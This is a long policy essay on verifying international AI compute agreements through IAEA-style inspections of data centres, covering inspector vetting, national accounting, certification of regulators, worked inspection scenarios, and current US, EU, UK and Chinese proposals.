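| Full consent | Nobody may inspect until the state accepts them, and it can change its mind at any time | The state can exclude every expert, or delay them all by not replying |
| Silence as acceptance | An inspector is approved unless the state objects by a deadline | Delays end, but a state that replies on time can still exclude everyone |
| Limited objections | The state may reject a fixed number of people a year without giving reasons | The losses have a ceiling, but the state can aim its objections at the best people |

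Suppose an international body has 40 inspectors, and only six of them can read the records of a large computing cluster well enough to spot a false entry. If a state had to approve every inspector, it could reject all six at once. If it were limited to three objections a year, it could still exclude three of them in the first year and the other three in the second. There should therefore also be a limit for each speciality, so that a state could exclude, say, only one of the six at a time.

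Late withdrawals of approval for inspectors, like Iran's in 2023, need a stricter rule. It could require the state to give reasons and to let the inspector stay until a successor has learned the job.

The more states that can reject inspectors, the fewer inspectors will be acceptable to all of them. If each of ten states turned down 10% of the inspectors at random, the share acceptable to all ten would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, which is 14 of the 40. If each turned down 20%, only about four would be left. With only two states, 26 would be left even at 20%. But rivals' objections would not be random, because each would probably reject the other's nationals, and many of the people who know these systems best are American or Chinese.

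A limit on objections and a rule that silence counts as acceptance would together protect the pool of inspectors better than either rule alone. The deadline for objecting would have to be shorter than the three months the Additional Protocol allows, because a company can complete a large training run in a month. States could also approve a list of inspectors before they are needed.

### Who keeps the accounts?

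The split between national accounting and international checking would transfer fairly easily to data centres. A national compute authority would license data centres, keep a list of their chips and collect figures on chip-hours. An international body would receive these accounts and check them against its own chip counts and meter readings. The national authority could fine a company or withdraw its licence.

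*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sketches what the national rules might contain. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a licence. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who were training the most advanced models.

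These duties would produce two records of the same computation whenever a developer rents its chips. If a cloud company bills for 20 million chip-hours and its customer reports using 17 million, someone has to explain the other 3 million. Nuclear accountants compare a shipper's figures with a receiver's in the same way. The check also works across borders if both national authorities send their figures to the international body. A developer that owns its data centres would need closer inspection because there are no supplier's records to compare with its own.

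### Certifying the regulator instead

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify that a country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. It would not normally inspect companies or verify accounts.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries against the UN agency's standards. If a country's oversight falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

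In the AI version, certified states would refuse to import AI-dependent products from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states AI chips. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Penalties would then follow automatically unless governments agreed to waive them, whereas Security Council members must agree before the Council can impose any.

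An audit can assess how well a country's rules work in practice. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rates countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this kind of monitoring as somewhat intrusive, and mentions that some observers have considered a more intrusive step, inspecting large data centres.

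Trager and colleagues prefer certification mainly because they think that if international staff examined the most advanced companies, those companies' secret methods would probably spread to other states. Under their plan, each government would examine its own companies. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, which should cost less than building its own agency.

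One weakness of the comparison with aviation is that governments don't want their own airliners to crash, and crashes are public, so other countries can respond. Britain, for example, stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. But a government might well want its own company to exceed a compute limit, and outsiders might never see any sign of it. Auditors would be reading files prepared by that same government, like nuclear inspectors who had a plant's plutonium accounts but could not measure the plutonium.

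Certification can therefore show that a regulator is competent, but it is poor evidence that the regulator is honest. It is much better suited to safety standards that most governments want to enforce anyway than to a compute limit between rivals.

### When an authority favours its own companies

Trager and colleagues warn that states may weaken their rules to give domestic companies an advantage, and that other states may then follow. An authority can do this by accepting generous estimates, without falsifying anything.

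Take the imaginary company with 100,000 chips, which had 20 million idle chip-hours in one quarter. Suppose it reports 33 million, and the national authority does not ask why. At 40% utilisation, the difference is worth:

13 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is almost twice the EU AI Act's threshold. A team auditing the authority might find a sensible rule on idle time, a record of a visit and a correctly signed form.

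An international body with its own power meter at the site would have a better chance, because busy chips use much more electricity than idle ones. It could also compare countries. If data centres in one country were idle 15% of the time and those elsewhere 9%, the body would have a reason to send inspectors there. This comparison would fail if most authorities were equally lenient.

Governments could also check each other, as the American aviation authority does with other countries. A rival has little reason to overlook a false report, though it may exaggerate a small error or use the visit to spy. Trager and colleagues mention direct monitoring of foreign companies as an option, but expect it to be controversial and say it could make the organisation's own certificate less valuable.

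The two plans could work side by side. Most countries have too few AI chips to train a model above the threshold, so certifying their regulators might be enough. Countries with large clusters would have to accept independent measurement too. The IAEA's original small quantities protocol shows the danger of exempting countries with small holdings from inspection altogether. Any country subject only to certification should have to report new chips promptly and admit inspectors who want to count them.

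### A visit to one data centre

Managed access, which lets nuclear inspectors answer their question without seeing secrets, should work well for counting chips. Imagine a data centre with five halls, each holding 1,000 servers with eight AI chips apiece. The operator has declared that three halls are training a model and the fourth runs a chatbot. The defence ministry rents the fifth. An international body notices that, at night, the fourth hall's power use looks like training. It gives 24 hours' notice that two inspectors will count chips and read records, and the state asks for managed access.

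To hide how it connects and cools its chips, the operator covers the network switches and pipes before the visit but leaves every server's serial number and power cable in view. The inspectors choose servers at random from a list the operator has already submitted. If 50 of the 5,000 servers were missing, checking 225 would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. At each server, a technician runs a test that identifies the chips by their built-in cryptographic keys. If each test takes five minutes, two inspectors working separately would each need a little over nine hours.

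A cover could also conceal an undeclared server. A server with eight powerful chips can draw about 10 kilowatts when busy, far more than a typical network switch, so the inspectors clamp a meter around the cable feeding each covered cabinet. The meter would miss a server that was switched off, but that server would not be training anything. If the meter stayed on the cable, it would show when someone turned the server on.

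The records are more sensitive than the hardware. The program that assigns work to the chips logs which job ran where, and for how long. The inspectors read this log at the data centre, on a computer with no outside connection. The company has replaced its customers' names with code numbers, and the inspectors may take away totals but no copies. To test the log, they compare it with the power readings for 50 half-hour periods picked at random.

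The company may fear that a computer provided by the inspectors will secretly copy its data, and the inspectors may fear that one provided by the company will show them false information. The two sides could start with several identical machines and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

The operator might also alter the log before the visit. The rules could require the operator to send the international body a hash of each day's log, so that inspectors could detect any later change. The hash does not prove that the original entries were true, so the inspectors still need the power readings.

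In this case, the log shows that engineers used the fourth hall's 8,000 chips to refine the chatbot for six hours on each of 20 nights and recorded the work as inference, so the report was false. The work took 960,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on chips like Nvidia's H100. Whether the company also broke a compute limit depends on how much computation had already gone into the chatbot.

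The defence ministry's hall is harder to verify. The ministry might let the inspectors count servers from the doorway, measure the power supply and examine the data cables leaving the hall. If the cables are too slow, the inspectors can rule out that the hall's chips joined the training run next door, but they still do not know what the hall was computing. These checks would be enough if the agreement exempted military work, but not if it covered all training.

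### How much warning?

A government can inspect a company without warning, but a state receiving foreign inspectors will want time to arrange escorts and cover its secrets. Notice periods for nuclear inspections range from two hours to a week.

Suppose the operator has 20 technicians who work in pairs, and each pair can remove two servers an hour. If they worked around the clock, they could hide this much hardware before the inspectors arrived:

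| Notice | Servers removed | Chips removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 | 320 |
| 24 hours | 480 | 3,840 |
| 1 week | 3,360 | 26,880 |

A day's notice of an inspection would let the operator remove enough chips to complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in about a month. A camera on the loading bay could solve much of this problem, since a lorry full of servers is hard to disguise.

Shorter notice does much less to stop someone hiding software. An engineer can halt a training run in seconds, so even two hours' notice is far too long. To find out what the declared chips were doing, inspectors would have to rely on records that the operator could not change afterwards, such as the daily hashes, and on meters that keep running between visits. Surprise visits would be most useful for finding undeclared chips.

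### Secrets that covers cannot protect

Covering a switch with a cloth hides very little that inspectors need, but some secrets are themselves part of the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security trade-off. To prove that it is keeping an agreement, a state has to reveal information that rivals may use against it.

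The trade-off is worse when the information is more sensitive and when more irrelevant detail comes with it. It is milder when rivals already know the information from satellites and spies, since revealing it then does no further harm. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security forces protected him, information that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have needed to see so much of the civilian biotechnology industry.

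For AI, even a list of chip locations can reveal too much. Inspectors want to confirm that every chip is where the state said it would be, but an army that depends on those chips does not want a rival to know where they are, because the rival could bomb or hack them. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers. Inspectors would check the hardware, and the army would then move the container to a secret location while monitoring equipment continued to report on it. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as weapons laboratories, so that later inspections do not expose it.

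One method for protecting code and model weights relies on a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. As a company's chips run, special hardware records cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it. The company later encrypts the data and sends it to the neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments and run a test approved by both sides, such as checking whether a training run stayed below the limit. Both sides learn the result, but the rival never sees the data.

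The recording hardware could be a security feature that some leading AI chips already have, or a new device on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

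The neutral data centre would be a very attractive target for spies, because the world's most valuable models would pass through it. Both sides would also have to trust its chips, although nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. They may find it easier to accept a smaller role for the site, in which inspectors settle most questions with counts, meters and logs and send only the unresolved ones there.

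Scher and Thiergart would use physical access to make up for missing technology, but Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable and too great a security risk to support an agreement alone. They still see it as a useful parallel check because governments can arrange it quickly. The disagreement is partly about timing, since an agreement that started next year would have to depend on visits. Its negotiators would have to accept that visitors would see more than a well-designed device would report.

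The trade-off is milder when a government inspects a company in its own country. The government can already compel the company to reveal secrets, and it can prosecute an official who leaks them. The company's main worry is that a competitor will hire the inspector.

### Whose inspectors, and at what salary?

Inspectors can work for another country's government rather than an international body. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Notice periods hardly mattered because the inspectors were always there.

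At a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties to study how common such arrangements are (*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Inspectors from a new or existing institution appeared in 47.4% of the multilateral cases but only 4.9% of the bilateral ones. In nearly all the bilateral cases, the two states inspected each other.

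The researchers see a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty, but their figures are more convincing about bilateral treaties. The percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones using an institution, so slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use one. Several mechanisms can also come from one treaty, so negotiators made fewer independent choices than the total suggests. If the United States and China reached an agreement by themselves, the record suggests that they would send their own inspectors, and each side would then have even more reason to want a veto.

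Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. This favours having an institution verify AI training compute, because continuous records are very important for that task.

Inspectors with AI expertise could be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers who build advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They also say that the chemical weapons inspectorate's seven-year limit on staff service already drives expertise away.

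The pay gap would affect only part of an inspectorate, because counting servers and checking meters does not require a senior engineer. The inspectorate might need a few dozen senior engineers to examine logs and design tests. Fifty of them at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, roughly a quarter of what the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2023. Governments could probably afford this, but they might find it awkward to pay an inspector several times as much as the head of the agency.

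Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that unusual readings should trigger inspections automatically. Under existing treaties, a state may have to accuse another before inspectors make a special visit, and they find that governments tend not to when a great power protects the suspect. An automatic rule would remove the need for an accuser. The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria, and such a rule might have triggered one, at least if the agency had been monitoring the reactor's site.

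False alarms would limit how sensitive the trigger could be. If 200 data centres reported every quarter and 5% of honest reports set it off, inspectors would make about 40 unnecessary visits a year. A rate of 1% would cut this to eight, but inspectors would have to tolerate larger unexplained amounts, which a cheat could exploit. A state could still refuse the visit, but the refusal would be on record, and no government would have needed to make the first accusation.

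A national regulator could adopt automatic triggers more easily, because its law could require an inspection whenever a company's unexplained chip-hours passed a fixed share of the total.

### What governments can do now

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint experts to do so. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Act gives the developer no veto over them. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

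These powers concern the model and its documentation. The articles that grant them, as adopted in 2024, do not mention entering a data centre or counting chips. In competition cases, however, Commission officials can enter a company's offices unannounced and copy its records. Legislators could adapt this procedure.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors are not public inspectors, because the companies hire them.

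Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It said it could make narrow redactions to their reports but could not otherwise veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which may publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

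Three proposals in Congress would move closer to public inspection. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

An evaluator who works in the building every day could learn about a training run that the company left out of its accounts. But someone who spends years among the same colleagues may become reluctant to report them. The regulator could rotate its evaluators, as long as each one overlapped with a successor who could learn how the company works. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give the regulator time to plan the rotation.

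## Would states accept an AI inspectorate on IAEA lines?

The United States and China would both have to agree before international inspectors could enter their data centres, and they would want something in return. States accept nuclear inspections as part of a similar exchange.

### The bargain behind nuclear inspections

According to Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought in the early 1960s that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

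Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed countries with that technology to helping them. Article VI committed every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The states without nuclear weapons also gained some security from each other, because forgoing the weapons was less risky if inspectors were checking their neighbours.

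The five nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept any inspections, though each later volunteered some civilian plants. Payne, writing in the *Spectator*, calls this winners' justice because the first countries to build the bomb then tried to stop others from getting it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says the voluntary offers were reportedly critical in calming other countries' commercial fears, but they did nothing to speed up disarmament.

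### What an AI agreement could offer

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that each country regulate its largest training runs, while an International AI Agency sets common standards and monitors compliance. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the latest AI chips. The United States and its allies would also train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies.

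Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would spread the benefits of the technology as well as police it. Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* suggests a similar deal, in which the United States and China share some of their AI technology with other countries.

Chips would appeal to the many countries that have few of them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, nine of which had no region with AI chips. But a country can download a finished model for free without admitting inspectors, and as these models improve, governments have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees such models as one of the best routes to AI for poorer countries. He wants an international body to make them safer and widen access.

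A bigger problem is that the countries most likely to want this deal have very little of the world's computing power. By the 2025 estimates Gomes cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. If every other country accepted inspections and those two did not, inspectors would see only about a tenth of the total. The United States would be selling chips in this deal, and China is trying to make its own.

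The United States and China might value limits on each other more than access to technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement under which the two countries would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI applications. Each country would give up its chance to pull ahead in exchange for the other doing the same. Because neither trusts the other, the draft relies heavily on verification.

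### Would the United States and China let inspectors in?

In a March 2026 report, the London think tank Chatham House judged enforceable agreements politically unworkable for now for both the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to restrict them by treaty. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The report suggests that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

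The history of arms control between rivals is more encouraging. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their missiles in 1972, they agreed to no inspections because the Soviets feared espionage, so each side monitored the other by satellite. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections, and Baker reports that it and two later treaties set quotas of 10 to 28 a year. The two countries also told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre.

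The two largest nuclear powers had largely escaped IAEA inspection, but they accepted visits from each other once both had to open their bases. China was not a party to those treaties and has much less experience of such visits. AI negotiators would also find it harder to start with a treaty that needs no visits, because satellite images can be used to count missile silos but do not show what a data centre is computing.

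The treaty banning chemical weapons is another precedent, and it gives no group of states special privileges. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that its inspectors can visit any member. The United States and China both belong. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at about 12 hours' notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The United States and China might accept an AI treaty with a similar exception, but they could use it to keep inspectors out of their most important data centres.

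### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works because its members control materials that others can't get elsewhere. They see no equivalent in AI. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms could reduce the need for such chips.

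Belfield considers the AI supply chain easier to control than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment that the main nuclear export-control group covers has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Both views can be right, because those few companies could dominate the market today and still lose their lead within a decade.

The cartel argument is a serious problem for Belfield's plan to use chips as a reward, but it is a weaker objection to inspection. Inspectors still check Japan even though it can enrich its own uranium. An AI inspectorate could likewise count the chips a country makes itself, as long as it could also monitor the factories.

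Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero made the related point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, so the United States can offer nuclear co-operation to nearly 50 countries while holding them to peaceful uses. The line between peaceful and military uses is less sharp than they suggest, since some countries make reactor fuel from separated plutonium. But AI has no comparable line, because one training run can produce a model that helps both doctors and hackers. Governments would be more likely to accept inspections limited to the largest data centres, because these would leave most businesses alone.

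Their third objection is that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while an AI model that is slightly better than its rivals makes only a modest difference. Governments might therefore ignore a small breach of a compute limit, or argue that the limit was arbitrary. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea unproven.

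Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that IAEA methods would not work because AI is software and, unlike nuclear material, leaves no measurable physical traces. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which requires enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The 2026 experiments with power readings support him on large training runs, but Afina and Lewis's objection still holds for models that anyone can download.

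Both pairs of critics suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a better model. But that agency also sends inspectors to foreign factories that make medicines for the American market. Foreign companies admit them because they want to sell in America, and AI companies might do the same. Such inspections would help make products safe but would do little about a secret training run whose model never went on sale.

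### Agreeing on the danger

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argues that states must agree that a threat is credible, and on what it consists of, before they act against it together. He thought nobody had yet shown a credible way that AI could destroy the world. Belfield replies that safety tests of new models can provide the missing evidence.

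Staff at AI companies have since become more worried. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

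Agreement about the danger may still not be enough. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years later. Baker credits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with convincing leaders to do more.

### What the attacks on Iran suggest

Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* in June 2025, during the bombing. He likes the idea of an AI agency, which he thinks would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA arguably had both access and credibility, and he saw little doubt about its main findings on Iran. Since this did not prevent a war, he concludes that an AI agency might be necessary but would not be sufficient.

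Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but the United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, inspectors could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but monitoring the top thousand would be much harder. They might also struggle to learn whether a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down research.

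States might have little time to respond if an AI inspectorate found a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks a dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds. He hopes AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but each country would then have to trust the auditors' software.

A government could also reasonably ask whether admitting inspectors would make its valuable data centres safer. Iran had admitted nuclear inspectors for decades and was attacked anyway. But it had also hidden nuclear work from them, so its case does not show that honest co-operation is useless.

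Wasil separates finding a violation from punishing it. The chemical weapons organisation suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but opposition in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria, blocked stricter measures. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council penalty against themselves. In an AI treaty between them, the main deterrent to cheating would be that the other side could stop complying too. The United States, for example, left the 1987 missile treaty after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. The threat to stop complying works only if inspectors discover the cheating before it gives one side a decisive lead.

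A treaty might be worthwhile even if it eventually collapsed. Wasil argues that AI agreements should aim to gain time for safety research and need not delay advanced AI forever.

### How long nuclear verification took

Almost 14 years passed between the IAEA's founding in July 1957 and the Board's approval of its model inspection agreement in April 1971. The agency's powers grew in stages:

| Year | What the new rules covered | Years since the founding |
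|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Small reactors | 4 |
| 1968 | Reactors of every size, and fuel and reprocessing plants | 11 |
| 1971 | All of a state's peaceful nuclear material, under the model agreement | 14 |
| 1997 | Wider access to look for undeclared work, under the Additional Protocol | 40 |

AI could change radically in 14 years. According to Belfield, GPT-4, released in 2023, took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, released in 2019. A treaty based on the hardware and training methods of its first year could be obsolete before inspectors started work.

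But writing inspection rules takes less time than the 14 years suggest. Most of that time passed before governments had agreed that inspections should be compulsory. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, the Board approved the model agreement in about 13 months, partly because the agency already had years of experience inspecting reactors. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also argued in 2023 that AI regulation need not take decades.

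Baker recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and that governments start with a limited inspection system they can expand later. Early nuclear negotiators regarded unannounced inspections as an unacceptable violation of sovereignty, but later negotiators accepted them after years of experience with inspectors. Harack and colleagues estimate that the technology needs about five years of serious work, which is another reason to start before the diplomats finish.

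A limited system must also be easy to change. The IAEA could adopt new equipment by a majority vote, but each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately, and many still have not. An AI treaty could let its governing board update compute limits and inspection methods by vote. Governments may resist this because a future majority could use such votes to weaken the rules.

The treaty banning nuclear tests has never taken effect, because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation has already built most of a network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Checks inside data centres are more like those inspections than like remote sensing, so governments would probably have to begin with trials in their own countries or their allies'.

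Belfield proposes a similar sequence. National AI safety institutes would test new models, share the results and agree on standards at international summits. An agency would then compare companies' published promises with what they did, and try out remote monitoring. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. The early steps are easy to accept because they require little of governments, but none of them would reveal a hidden training run.

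### What governments are proposing now

The most prominent current proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. It would be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would aim to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors, and that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks".

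The experts are the closest equivalent to inspectors in the announcement, which does not propose an inspectorate, a right to enter data centres or an account of training compute. The AI Security Institute is offering companies independent tests of their models and will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Baker's advice points towards doing some of this in the opposite order. If Britain tried inspections at home first, it could show other governments what inspections involve and how much they reveal.

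The United States is a more immediate obstacle. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition alone could keep an inspectorate out of the compact. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

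China has been more willing to support new institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, emphasizing sharing technology with developing countries. This resembles the nuclear bargain's promise of access to civilian technology, but without the inspections. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has inspectors.

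Some of the companies that inspectors would visit seem more willing than their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' July call for international tools to control the pace of AI development, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They have a commercial reason to do so, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies want government-backed guidance that would hold all of them to the same rules, with verification that they were slowing down.

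The AI Frontiers article proposes that the United States and China give human auditors comprehensive access to each other's leading AI companies, which it calls "whole-lab inspections". A version on the forum LessWrong argues that such auditors might find banned training runs easily. These inspections would not have to wait for new monitoring technology, but they would require far more openness than counting chips does. American companies would have to let auditors working for their country's main rival watch their most valuable research, and China would have to grant the kind of access that, according to Chatham House, it cannot accept.

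IFP, an American think tank, recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States and China use their existing formal dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures together. Experts from both countries could test ways of counting chips or reading power meters before either government had agreed to any limit.
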